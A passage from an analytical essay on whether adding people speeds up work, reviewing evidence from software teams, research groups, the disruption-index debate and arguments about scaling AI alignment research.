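After both corrections, about 85 percent of projects had an exponent above 1 by Sornette's method, compared with 37 percent by Scholtes's. Roughly half of the original gap between the two methods remained. Gut and Goldman did not test how window lengths affected the results, and those lengths may well account for much of the remaining gap.

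Scholtes's question is more relevant to a manager deciding whether to recruit, because it concerns how many people belong to a project rather than how many are active in a given week. But his answer probably exaggerates the loss, because he counts someone who sent in one fix as a full member of the team, which a company wouldn't do.

How a team divides its work also matters. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Murić and colleagues that measured "effective team size" in projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Ten people who contribute equally have an effective size of ten, but if one of them does 91 percent of the work and the others do 1 percent each, the effective size is about 1.6. Total output grew faster than headcount, though less so beyond ten people. Productivity was higher when the effective size was small, and Gut and Goldman note that this resembles Brooks's surgical team.

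### A sample across team sizes

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) tried to settle the matter with a better sample in *Big Data = Big Insights?*. They weren't neutral, since they included all three people who wrote the 58-project study. They started from a database of 125 million repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and removed copies, one-person projects and collections that weren't software. Most of the remaining projects had tiny teams, so the researchers drew equal numbers from ten size bands, from 2–4 people up to 872–1,711. After further checks, they had 201 projects, with more than 100,000 developers and 3 million commits.

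The study divided each project's history into 42-week windows and counted everyone who changed code in a window as a team member. Its eight measures of output included commits, characters changed, and changes in the number of functions and in the complexity of the code. Simplifying code counted as output too. Output per person fell with team size on all eight measures.

Gote and colleagues then controlled for how many colleagues' code each person edited and for the share of edits that people made to code they didn't own. With these controls, doubling a team was associated with 22 to 30 percent less output per person. The table shows their results converted to total output, with the range covering all eight measures.

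| Comparison | Fall in output per person when a team doubles | Total output | Returns exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size alone | 13–21% | 1.58–1.74 times | 0.66–0.80 |
| Same editing pattern | 22–30% | 1.39–1.56 times | 0.48–0.64 |

The first row is the better guide to what happens when a real team doubles, because editing patterns change as teams grow. In teams of up to about 50 developers, people edit the code of more colleagues as the team gets larger, and those who do tend to produce more. The second row excludes this benefit. It may also exclude some of the output it is meant to explain, since anyone who changes a lot of code will come across more colleagues' work. In both rows, the larger team produces more in total.

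Editing other people's code was associated with lower output. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) uses such edits as a proxy for coordination cost, because people have to understand what someone else wrote and fit their changes to it. The association agrees with Parnas's argument for modules that people can work on separately. However, the data can't show whether editing other people's code slows people down or whether difficult code needs more people to work on it.

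Gote and colleagues also looked for an ideal team size. Output per person was highest at 7 people on one of the eight measures and at 19 on another, but they warned against taking these numbers literally, and the peaks disappeared once they controlled for editing patterns. Total output also keeps rising well beyond these sizes. On the curve that peaks at 7, it rises until the team has well over a thousand people. The curve that peaks at 19 is based on Halstead effort, a formula that uses the length and vocabulary of a piece of code to estimate how much mental work it took. On that curve, total output starts to fall somewhere around 500 or 600 people.

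Team size is also a poor predictor of a particular team's output per person. Size alone explained only 2 to 11 percent of the variation, depending on the measure. Among small teams, the most productive produced thousands of times as much per person as the least productive.

Gote and colleagues thought that editing patterns could explain the earlier dispute. Among teams whose members edit the code of equally many colleagues, larger teams produce less per person. But in a sample of mostly small projects, members of slightly larger teams edit the code of more colleagues than members of very small teams do. This difference can make output per person seem to rise with team size, an example of Simpson's paradox. It can't be the whole explanation, because output per person fell with team size in most of Sornette's projects when measured with Scholtes's method, and those projects were mainly small.

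### What held up in a replication

*Oops!...I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) checks whether Gote and colleagues' result depends on the software that extracts the data. It repeats the analysis on ten of the original projects with four extraction tools and three of the eight measures. Output per person fell with team size in every case.

The size of the fall varied much more. The next table gives the results as exponents for total output, without controls for editing patterns.

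| Measure | Original data, same ten projects | Four tools |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.55 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| Functions changed | 0.48 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Halstead effort | 0.65 | −0.21 to −0.03 |

The negative exponents in the last row are the closest these open-source data come to showing negative returns, but they are weak evidence. Only one of the four estimates is more than two standard errors below zero, and all four come from the same ten projects. Hoess and colleagues also had to reconstruct a missing part of the original code with help from one of the original researchers, which may explain why the new figures differ so much from the old ones.

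The estimates for the controls also varied between tools. With three of the tools, people who edited more colleagues' code produced more, but with the fourth they produced less. That tool doesn't record the direction of an edit, so Hoess and colleagues had to use a cruder measure. The controlled estimates still showed output per person falling with all four tools, but the size of the drop, 22 to 30 percent, is less certain than its direction.

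### Commercial projects

Commercial projects have budgets and delivery dates, which most open-source projects lack. QSM, which sells project-estimation software, has a database of more than 10,000 completed projects. The company benefits when managers believe they need such data, and its findings come from its own articles, not independent research.

QSM's 2009 blog post *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law* compared projects that had unusually large teams with the average for projects of similar size. Small projects with large teams finished on time or somewhat early by industry standards, but above about 100,000 lines of code, projects with large teams took about as long as average. Projects with large teams also had more defects and cost far more, from three times the average at 50,000 lines to almost eight times at a million.

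Wages make up most of the cost of software, so a project that costs eight times the average and takes the average time has probably used about eight times as many people without finishing any sooner. That would mean an exponent close to zero, much worse than the figures for open-source projects. But managers may assign more people to projects that are harder or already in trouble, and these would have been slow and expensive anyway. QSM suspected that some of the managers had little choice.

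*Small Teams Deliver Lower Cost Higher Quality*, a later QSM study, divided 1,060 IT projects completed between 2005 and 2011 into those with up to four full-time staff and those with five or more, and it also favoured the smaller teams. A column in *Communications of the ACM* similarly concluded from QSM's almanac that larger teams cost a lot more and seldom save time.

Results from another industry database are less clear. Lavazza and colleagues, whose study Gut and Goldman summarise, discarded more than half of its records because of poor quality. They could not tell from most of their analyses of the rest whether productivity rises or falls with scale.

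### The shortest possible schedule

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer considers Brooks's law harmful folk wisdom. In a 2019 post for Communications of the ACM, he argued that it describes bad management. In his view, adding people to meet a deadline without reorganising the work will cause communication problems, but a competent manager can enlarge a team successfully and would be foolish to rule it out.

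Meyer prefers what he calls the Shortest Possible Schedule theorem, a result from a 2006 book by McConnell. It starts from a project's nominal schedule, the optimum that standard estimating methods produce. A manager can shorten this schedule by spending more, mostly on people, but by no more than about 25 percent. A 12-month project could therefore finish in nine months but not in eight, however many people worked on it. McConnell compared several published studies and cost models, which gave different costs for a given saving in time but the same limit.

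Like Amdahl's law, this sets a ceiling on speed-up, here about 1.33 over the nominal plan. The result is less well established than the word "theorem" suggests, and Meyer describes it as empirical, not logical. Some of the curves come from cost models, which are equations for predicting schedules, and the curves may agree partly because the models share assumptions.

The theorem limits how much time a larger team could save compared with the nominal plan. It doesn't refute Brooks's law, which, as Meyer acknowledges, is about adding people to a project that is already late.

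Meyer's point about management is plausible, and the project Stutzke described, which doubled its staff and met its original schedule, may be an example. But the point is hard to test unless someone judges the managers before the outcome is known. Another post in Communications of the ACM comes close to defining a good manager as one to whom the law doesn't apply. By that definition, any project that slips after hiring had a bad manager, so no evidence could count against the claim.

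### Adding people to a late project

Comparing large teams with small ones tests for diminishing returns, but it can't show what happens when people join a late project. QSM's analysis, which Project Times' *Adding Manpower to a Late Software Project Makes it Later* describes more fully, uses each project's average staff. A project that had ten people throughout therefore looks the same as one that had five for the first half and then grew to fifteen in a crisis.

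The open-source studies do follow projects as they grow, so their data include the arrival of newcomers. But these projects rarely have a fixed list of features and a delivery date, so it is often unclear what "late" would mean. Newcomers also choose when to join, and a project that is going well probably attracts more of them. A 42-week window is also too long to detect a short disruption. If three newcomers slow a team down for a month and then speed it up for the next eight, the data will show only the net gain.

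Much of the work on late additions still consists of models and arguments. *Teaching Theorizing in Software Engineering Research* (2024) cites a simulation by Hsia and colleagues in which every project has a cutoff date before which a manager can still add enough people to meet the deadline. This agrees with Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's model, which is also a simulation. *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law* (2019), published more than 40 years after the law, adds the psychology of how groups develop to Brooks's own reasons and ends by recommending empirical research on adding people late in a project.

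A direct test would take projects equally far behind schedule and compare those that added people with those that didn't. It would require a record of the work remaining when the newcomers arrived, which McConnell found that managers often lack. Researchers would also have to account for managers adding people to the projects in the worst trouble, which would tend to finish later whether or not the new people helped.

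## What scientific data show about research group size

Larger research groups publish more papers but fewer per person, much as larger software teams produce less code per person. However, a research group usually has one senior leader and several students and junior researchers, so its average member becomes less experienced as it grows. This would lower output per person even if coordination took no time.

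### Papers from 398 biology groups

For *Research groups* (2015), Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker asked 2,849 biologists at UK universities how many people worked in their groups. They analysed the 398 who replied and had been at the same university for the previous five years. The average group had 7.3 people including its leader, and the average leader had published 22 papers in those five years. A leader's papers are a reasonable stand-in for the group's because leaders in the sciences commonly publish with their students and junior colleagues (*Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, 2022).

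The number of papers a group published rose with its size. The returns exponent was 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 48 percent more. The standard error was 0.06, so the exponent almost certainly lies between 0 and 1. Size explained less than a fifth of the variation in output, which ranged from no papers to 177 per group.

An exponent of 0.57 seems to mean that each new member adds less than the one before. Cook and colleagues checked this by fitting a straight line to the same data:

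papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × members other than the leader

| Members other than the leader | Papers | Papers per head, counting the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 29.1 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 48.1 | 2.3 |

On this line, the second member and the twentieth both add 1.9 papers. Output per head falls because the leader's higher output is averaged over more people, not because the group becomes less efficient. Yet the table's groups of three and eleven people give an exponent of 0.57. An exponent alone can't show whether later members produce less than earlier ones or the leader produces more than any of them.

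If larger groups were losing efficiency, the line should bend downwards. Cook and colleagues added a squared term, which allows for a bend or even a peak, but it did not significantly improve the fit. A different formula that also allowed for a curve produced an almost straight line. These tests can't rule out losses in very large groups, since most of the groups had fewer than ten people and the largest had 31.

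The line also doesn't show that hiring one more person would produce 1.9 more papers. Cook and colleagues counted members on the day the leaders were contacted but counted papers from the preceding five years, so some groups may have grown because they had published well. Able leaders probably also attract more staff. Cook and colleagues added that a leader's own contribution might shrink as the group grows. If it does, the other members must be contributing more than 1.9 papers each for the line to stay straight.

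At face value, a new leader adds about as many papers as five new members. Cook and colleagues concluded that funders would get more papers by supporting more leaders with small groups, unless other members cost less than a fifth as much as a leader. They acknowledged that appointing more leaders would probably lower the average quality of leaders, in which case the next leader would add fewer than 10.1 papers.

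Citations per paper also rose slightly with group size, with an exponent of 0.12, or about 9 percent when group size doubled. An average per paper would not be expected to double with the group, although Cook and colleagues described the small rise as another case of diminishing returns. Combining this exponent with the one for paper count suggests that a group's total citations grew with an exponent of roughly 0.7. The Scientist's *Lab Size Study Stirs Debate* reported that an earlier version of the study put the best size for well-cited work at 10 to 15 members, but the published version describes only the weak rise.

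Jeremy Berg, a former director at the US National Institutes of Health, found that laboratories' output of papers peaked at about $750,000 of funding a year and then declined, which would mean negative returns beyond that point. The agency later required extra review of grants to well-funded laboratories. Cook and colleagues objected that Berg had given no statistical evidence for the peak. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* found that researchers' total publications rose with their public funding, but at a decreasing rate, at least below $1 million. That range includes Berg's peak. The study used a method designed to separate the effect of money from the tendency of productive researchers to win more of it. But money also pays for equipment, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adding people.

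A count of papers does not measure how well a group trains its newcomers. The University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025) reports that, in a study of more than 1.5 million researchers, those who had trained in larger groups tended to have more impact but were less likely to stay in academia. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* mentions competition for the mentor's time as a possible reason. If that is right, a large group can publish a lot while producing fewer of the experienced researchers its field will need later.

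### Worse coordination but more output

The groups in the UK study each worked in one department. *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues, 2013) followed 549 research groups that varied in how many disciplines and institutions they spanned, and compared their publications and citations before their projects began with those five to nine years later. Larger groups were more productive, but an extra member added less when the group spanned more disciplines or institutions. This fits Cummings and Kiesler's earlier finding that projects involving more universities coordinated less and achieved less.

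Cummings (2018), in *Science Policy Research Report*, reviewed the wider literature. Most studies based on scientists' reports of how well they worked together found that larger teams had more trouble coordinating. Yet most studies based on counts of papers, patents and citations found that larger teams produced more, and none found that size lowered output or made no difference overall. The coordination studies covered between 62 and 491 teams. Several of the output studies covered millions of teams but had no information about how those teams worked.

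Both findings can be true, because one is about coordination losses and the other is about total output after those losses. In the earlier communication model with c at 0.03, ten people lose a larger share of their time than five do but still produce about two-thirds more. Those ten people would probably complain about coordination in a survey, even though a count of their papers would show that the team was productive.

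Cummings suggested another possibility, that a long list of authors makes work look better than it is. Grant panels, editors and readers may take the number of people on a project as a sign of quality. In one grant review he studied with Kiesler, funded proposals had more people and more universities than unfunded ones, even when reviewers had given them equal ratings before the panel met. If so, larger teams would get more money and attention without having done better research.

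The review also gives Cummings's opinion on whether to fund one team of 15 or three teams of five, a choice no study had tested. He expected the team of 15 to publish more if its members could work fairly independently, and the three small teams to publish more if the work required combining different disciplines or closely connected tasks.

### Teams that never publish

Most large studies define a team as the people listed on a published paper, so they miss teams that fell apart, lost their funding or found nothing worth publishing. Cummings called this the main weakness of even the better studies, because a team appears in them only if it forms, applies for a grant, wins it, does the work together, writes a paper and gets it published.

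Suppose 100 teams of three and 100 teams of twelve start projects. Eighty of the small teams publish a paper, with 20 citations on average, and 50 of the large teams publish one, with 30 citations on average. In a database of published papers, the large teams would average 50% more citations per paper. If the teams that published nothing are also counted, the small teams average 16 citations and the large teams 15, even though the large teams used four times as many people.

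The number of authors can also differ from the number of people who did the work. Cummings described a team of five that loses two people before applying for a grant, gains two as a condition of funding, loses two during the research and adds two while writing the paper. The paper has five authors, but nine people took part. Successful teams may attract more people, as successful open-source projects probably do.

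Some of these problems may favour small teams. If small teams give up more often because they have less money or fewer people to replace someone who leaves, published papers will make them look better than they are. Without records of the teams that failed, nobody can tell whether the data overstate the performance of small teams or large ones.

Cummings rated studies by how well they could establish cause and effect, and no published study of science teams reached his top category. None had randomly assigned scientists to teams of different sizes. In the experiments that did assign team size at random, such as Mao and colleagues' typhoon-mapping experiment, online workers and students worked on tasks that lasted minutes or hours.

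Research from 2025 and 2026 has not filled the gap. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) reports that medium- and large-scale research on science teams is scarce. It attributes this to a lack of funding and the difficulty of recruiting whole teams of busy scientists, some of whom may doubt the methods of social science. The National Academies urge funders to pay for studies of teams while they work, which would make rigorous experiments easier.

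Some recent studies use causal language or methods but don't test the effect of team size. *Do more heads imply better performance?* (2026) reports "causal effects" obtained by matching similar papers, but it compares teams with high and low proportions of "thought leaders" rather than teams of different sizes. Matching also can't account for unrecorded differences, and the comparison includes only teams that published.

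Chandra and Xu (2025), in *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, used the more convincing method of following scientists who moved between institutions. Those who moved to stronger institutions gained about as much as those who moved to weaker ones lost. Chandra and Xu attributed this more to the people around the scientists than to research funding or the concentration of research in one place. A similar study could follow scientists who move between large and small groups, but it would have to separate the effect of group size from that of the leader's ability.

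### Studies of economies of scale

Funders often face the related question of whether to concentrate money in a few places. Research has economies of scale if the cost of each unit of output falls as an organisation does more of it, for example because more people share an expensive machine. It has diseconomies of scale if that cost rises. Total output can still grow when there are diseconomies of scale, so they correspond to falling average output rather than to Brooks's law.

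*Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* (Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues, 2017) examined 51 papers on scale. Nine reported different results for different circumstances. Of the other 42 papers, 15 found economies of scale, nine found diseconomies, seven found that scale made no difference to efficiency, and three found economies that turned into diseconomies beyond some size. The remaining eight had no clear result.

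The answer depended on what the researchers meant by scale.

| Finding | Research teams | Universities and institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | 3 | 9 |
| Diseconomies of scale | 3 | 3 |
| No effect of scale | 3 | 0 |
| Economies, then diseconomies | 2 | 1 |
| Not clear | 1 | 0 |

The studies of universities tend to find economies of scale, while those of research teams show no clear tendency either way. This may be because a large university can spread the cost of buildings, equipment and support staff over many researchers without asking them to work on the same project, whereas a team that doubles in size gets less of that benefit and needs more coordination. But Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues found no quantitative study that separated these influences. They also did not grade the 51 papers by quality, so careful and poor studies count equally in these totals.

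Within a single study, Adams and Griliches found diseconomies of scale in the number of publications but economies of scale in the number of citations. A funder who wanted many papers would therefore have drawn the opposite conclusion about scale from one who wanted influential papers.

The papers that found a turning point put it at very different group sizes. Kretschmer found that diseconomies of scale might begin between 6 and 12 members. Kenna and Berche put the limit at about 41 for medical sciences, 21 for biology and 11 for economics and statistics, and thought that larger groups found it increasingly hard to communicate. They measured quality using grades from the UK's national research assessment. A grade describes the general standard of a group's work, so it can fall while the amount of good work is still rising. Like the peaks in output per person in the open-source data, these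 limits are not the sizes at which adding another person reduces the total amount of good work.

### The disruption index

A count of papers gives the same weight to a refinement of an old method as to the start of a new field. If small groups were better at starting new fields, a funder who looked only at counts would make groups too large. Several researchers have tried to measure this difference from how later papers cite earlier ones, and they now disagree about the result.

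Their main tool is the disruption index. For a given paper, researchers sort later papers into those that cite it but none of the works in its reference list (F), those that cite both it and at least one of those works (B), and those that cite only the older works (R). Then

disruption = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

If ten later papers cite only the new paper, four cite it together with its references, and six cite only the references, the score is (10 − 4) ÷ 20, or 0.3. A score of 1 means that later authors cite the paper but none of its references. A score of −1 means that they always cite it together with its references, and researchers call such a paper "developmental".

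Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They found that small teams' work was more disruptive and large teams' work more developmental.

An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent for citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent for disruption. Ten-person teams were 50 percent more likely than single authors to write a highly cited paper. Larger teams mostly built on recent, popular work, while smaller ones drew more on older and less familiar ideas.

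To separate the effect of team size from the kind of person who works in small teams, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author and adjusted for subject. Nearly two-thirds of the difference between small and large teams remained, which rules out the simplest explanation, that inventive people prefer to work alone. But adjusting for subject may not capture how an author chooses a team for each project. The same person may take a new idea to one trusted colleague and join a team of twenty for a routine trial.

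Two exceptions make it harder to attribute disruptiveness to small team size itself. Among papers that acknowledged money from major government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues thought that cautious reviewers, or the need to keep to a funded plan, might explain this. The pattern also did not hold in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences but the data covered only journals.

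### Whether the index is biased against large teams

Critics suspected that the index was measuring the length of reference lists. A paper with 60 references tends to score lower than one with 10 because later authors have more chances to cite one of its references. In studies published from 2024 onward, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli controlled for the number of references and citations and found that disruption rose slightly with team size.

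Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, defended the original finding. They reproduced the critics' result but traced it to counting only citations from a paper's first five years. When they counted ten or more years of citations, disruption fell with team size in the same statistical model. They attributed this to small teams' ideas taking longer to catch on. The result also held when they scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 over both five and twenty years, so it did not come from comparing older papers with newer ones.

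Huang and Xie (October 2026) reported the opposite in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, using a database of about 60 million publications, of which they scored 47 million. The ordinary index again fell with team size, but they attributed this mainly to the length of reference lists. The average score dropped steeply as the number of references rose to about 30, then stayed near zero. When they shuffled the citations at random, which removes any real disruption from the data, about 85 percent of the drop remained. This is strong evidence that the index is flawed, at least for comparing papers with reference lists of different lengths.

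It is less clear that this flaw explains the difference between team sizes. For papers from the 2000s, Huang and Xie's supplement gives an average of 32.9 references for single authors, 27.9 for teams of four and 34.8 for teams of ten or more. Teams of four have shorter lists on average than single authors, so average length can't explain why they would score lower. Huang and Xie's argument depends more on the spread around the average, because single authors write more of the papers with very short lists, which get the highest scores.

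To correct for this, they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years or thirty. The deletions may correct too much, though. If a paper loses the reference to its most important predecessor, later papers that cite both will be counted as citing only the new paper, which raises its score. Single authors' papers kept all their references and got no such boost. Huang and Xie acknowledged that deleting references changes which predecessors a paper has, and presented the exercise as a check on the index, not as proof of cause and effect.

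The main result uses a new measure, the One-Reference Disruption Index, or 1D. It scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results, so a longer reference list doesn't automatically lower the score. The average score was 0.19 for single authors and 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The supplement gives a rise of only 0.019, which doesn't match those figures.

Huang and Xie tested 1D on six collections of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers. On 1D, a randomly chosen prize paper outscored a randomly chosen ordinary paper 98 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent on the ordinary index. In two other collections, the ordinary index ranked breakthroughs below ordinary papers more often than above them.

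### The reply to Huang and Xie

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), a group that includes the first author of the 2019 study, replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They argue that 1D makes almost any important paper look disruptive. Their example is a Nobel-winning paper that reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, in sodium atoms. The paper extended an existing discovery, since another team had made a condensate in rubidium shortly before. It scores −0.55 on the ordinary index and +0.61 on 1D. The ordinary index classed 107 of 511 Nobel papers as developmental, and 106 of those 107 scored positive on 1D.

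The cause is arithmetic. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100. At most 100 later papers can cite both, so at least 900 cite the paper without that reference, and the pair scores at least 0.8. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones. 1D counts them equally, so the obscure ones can outweigh the predecessor that mattered most.

This weakens the test on prize papers. They are usually highly cited, and a highly cited paper will score high against its obscure references whether or not it was disruptive. Huang and Xie showed that the length of reference lists could not explain 1D's success, but the number of citations might, which is more worrying. Lin and colleagues also found that ignoring the minus sign on the ordinary index improved its ability to pick out Nobel papers from 78 to 89 percent. A measure can therefore get better at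 identifying important work while no longer distinguishing disruption from development.

The same arithmetic could make large teams look disruptive. Their papers tend to attract more citations, and Lin and colleagues found that, among papers by teams of the same size, 1D rose with the length of the reference list. Huang and Xie defined a version of 1D that gives more weight to heavily cited references, which should reduce the problem, but they reported their results for the unweighted version. Checking whether the weighted version also rises with team size would test their conclusion.

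Lin and colleagues' own evidence supports only half of the 2019 claim. Among papers with equal numbers of references, they found that teams were more likely than single authors to fall in the most developmental 5 percent, especially teams of ten or more. This comparison is a better way to account for reference lists because it doesn't require deleting anything. But it doesn't cover the most disruptive 5 percent, and small teams could be less developmental without being more disruptive. Lin and colleagues also found no consistent relation between the ordinary index and the length of reference lists in 9.4 million journal articles, whereas Huang and Xie found a steep one in their larger and broader collection.

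For now, there is better support for the claim that very large teams do more developmental work than for the claim that either small or large teams are more disruptive. The differences in disruption are also small. In Huang and Xie's data, the average score on the ordinary disruption index, which runs from −1 to 1, was highest for papers with the shortest reference lists and fell by less than 0.02 to its lowest point as the lists grew longer. Team size made less difference than that.

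Both measures also leave out papers that nobody has cited. In Huang and Xie's database, 39 percent of single-author papers and about 15 percent of papers by teams of ten or more were uncited. The remaining single-author papers are a more select group than the remaining team papers, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a typical person working alone achieves.

Neither measure accounts for how many people worked on a paper. If ten people write one paper that scores 0.25 on 1D, a funder would still need to know how many papers those ten would have written separately, and how many of those papers would have been important.

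## Whether the same costs apply to alignment research

The studies of software teams and laboratories did not cover alignment research, so they can only suggest what happens when more people join it. People in the field have mostly argued about this from experience and the history of science. Much of the argument responds to Nate Soares, who doubts that extra people can make up for a shortage of time. Training programmes have also begun to publish figures on applicants and mentors, which provide evidence about some of the costs Brooks described.

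### Serial and parallel work

In 2022, Soares argued that only some alignment research can use many people at once. Work that stays close to observing current AI systems is the easiest to do in parallel, because many people can observe at the same time. Work that needs new concepts, such as a theory of minds or of optimisation, is more serial. Soares thought it might depend on one person spending several years alone rethinking the subject, and compared it with Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's work on algebraic geometry. In the worst case, a field has to train a new generation in half-right concepts before anyone can replace them. He placed much of the alignment research of the time between these extremes.

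He illustrated the point with invented numbers. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, which nobody can shorten. Forty people would need 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, and 400 people would take just as long.

Only a tenth of the labour in this example is serial, but that tenth determines the finish date for any team of 40 or more. Soares used the example to argue against research that helps with alignment but also brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. If AGI is 26 years away and such research brings it two years closer, the serial work can't be finished in time, even if the research also completes the other 900 person-years of work.

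The arithmetic is right, but the size of the serial part is an assumption, and Soares supported it by analogy with the history of mathematics and physics. One critic objected that his examples all came from theory, which is unusually serial, and that engineering can speed up a great deal in wartime. Soares's defenders answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. They expected large numbers of engineers to become useful once someone found a framework. Both sides could agree that well-specified work is easier to divide among people but disagree about how much of alignment is well specified.

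Another objection was that people may only learn which conceptual problems matter from the results of parallel work. If so, adding experimenters could shorten the serial part by showing early that some questions are the wrong ones.

### Researchers who do not stack

Soares argued in 2023 that alignment researchers do not stack, because someone with the skill and drive to lead research usually starts a new direction instead of joining an existing one. His examples included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two early leaders of the field, whose research programmes he thought gained nothing from each other. Leaders sometimes find one or two like-minded collaborators, and Soares guessed that with their help and good operational support, a leader might work about twice as fast. He had also tried several ways of getting potential research leaders to pursue one direction together, and had failed.

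He attributed this to the size of the space to explore. Few people have an intuition that could guide them towards a solution, and those who do will probably head somewhere new. He thought many fields had started this way and did not consider it a mistake, but he worried about it because time might be short.

This is testimony from someone who knew the researchers and had tried to organise them. It covers a handful of people, and nobody measured their output. Soares also set a high standard for stacking, since four researchers who finish in a quarter of the time have a returns exponent of 1. The exponent was 0.57 for the UK biology groups and 0.66 to 0.80 for the open-source projects that Gote and colleagues studied. Most research fails to stack by this definition. Soares's stronger claim is that a direction gains almost nothing from a second leader and cannot progress at more than about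 twice the first leader's speed.

Even the stronger claim differs from Brooks's law. A researcher who starts a separate direction doesn't need to be trained by the people working on existing ones or communicate with them, so the existing work continues at the same speed. Ten leaders may well produce ten times as much research as one, but Soares is concerned that the date of the first solution may hardly change. Newcomers would delay that date only if they took time or attention from the people already at work.

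### When the first direction succeeds

Soares described a deliberately crude model in which every leader's research direction would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. In this model, a solution arrives 30 years after the first leader starts, no matter how many other leaders start later.

This result depends on every direction taking exactly the same time. One reply proposed an exponential distribution instead, in which a direction has the same chance of succeeding at every moment until it does. If each direction takes 30 years on average, ten independent ones together have ten times the chance of a success at any moment, so the first success takes three years on average. With n directions the average is 30 ÷ n years, which is as good as perfect stacking.

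That model errs in the other direction, because it allows a research programme to succeed on its first day and gives an average wait of less than four months for the first success among a hundred programmes. Conceptual research probably needs some minimum time. If each programme takes at least 20 years, plus an exponentially distributed time that averages 10 years, one programme still takes 30 years on average, but the first success among ten takes an average of 20 + 10 ÷ 10, or 21 years.

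| Independent directions | Exactly 30 years each | Exponential, mean 30 | At least 20, plus exponential, mean 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 21 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 20.1 |

The figures are average years until the first success. The models give the same average for a single direction, so knowing how long a typical research programme takes would not settle the dispute. The shortest possible time matters more. If only 15 years were available, pursuing ten directions would give a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success in the exponential model and no chance in the other two.

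The starting date matters too. If one direction begins now and nine others begin five years later, the average in the last model rises from 21 years to about 24.5. Nobody who starts in year 10 can finish before year 30. Like people who join a late software project, these latecomers may arrive too late to help, but they do no harm.

In all three models, every research direction works. Another reply was that most directions probably lead nowhere, and that nobody can tell which ones until someone has tried them. If so, trying more directions makes it more likely that someone succeeds.

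Directions may also differ in how valuable their results are. One reader simulated a field in which a few results are worth far more than the rest, and found that the value of the best result grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Growth that fast requires very extreme differences in value. If the chance of a result worth more than x falls as 1 ÷ x^α, the value of the best of n attempts grows as n^(1/α). Doubling the attempts multiplies that value by about 1.9 when α is 1.1, but only by about 1.4 when α is 2. The reader accepted that Soares's point still holds if every attempt needs a minimum amount of time.

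### Other replies to Soares

Researchers can help each other without collaborating. Someone who enters a field after others have tried the obvious approaches can read about the failures instead of repeating them, and so starts closer to a solution. Soares's model leaves out this form of stacking, which is also partly serial because the later researcher has to wait for the earlier results. Soares suggested that the first generation may not be able to see the workable paths.

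Another critic thought the comparison was misleading because no large project scales linearly. Nobody expects a million people to build a nuclear power station a thousand times faster than a thousand people could. The critic also argued that good researchers should not expect to be good at coordinating people, and should expect to fail at it several times. On this view, Soares's failed attempts are weak evidence that leading researchers can't work together, since an experienced manager might have done better.

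A researcher with a background in academia offered a different reason for the failures. They guessed that, even among competent people interested in the same topic, only 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000 pairs would think about a new problem similarly enough, and get on well enough, to make each other more productive. Ten leaders form 45 pairs, so even at 1 in 200 the chance that at least one pair matches is only about 20 percent. A hundred leaders form 4,950 pairs, which would give about 25 matches at the higher rate or five at the lower. The number of pairs counts against large teams in Brooks's argument, but here it would be a reason to expect more collaboration as the field grows. These odds are a guess, though, and people would still have to find their match.

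Habit may also partly explain why alignment researchers don't build more on each other's work. Academic journals expect authors to build on earlier work, but one critic thought alignment researchers earned more recognition from their peers by inventing their own methods.

Finally, alignment may not need decades of concept-building. One critic pointed out that machine learning has advanced without it. The critic added that if alignment did need it, there would be little hope under current methods, so people should plan for the case where repeated experiments are enough. The first point is an analogy with a neighbouring field, and the second is a reason to choose experimental work but not evidence that it will be enough.

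### Four costs in two kinds of work

Much of the disagreement comes from treating alignment research as one activity, when it includes both empirical and conceptual work. Empirical work includes evaluations of what AI systems can do and how they behave, and experiments comparing models trained in different ways. Conceptual work includes the theory of agency, which is about what it means for a system to pursue goals, and work on what would count as success. The table compares how the costs in Brooks's argument, and the cost of duplication, probably apply to each.

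| Cost | Empirical work | Conceptual work | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up | Months, with little scheduled mentoring | Probably longer, with somewhat more mentoring | Programme figures and testimony |
| Communication | Low between separate projects | Higher where people share a theory | Programme descriptions |
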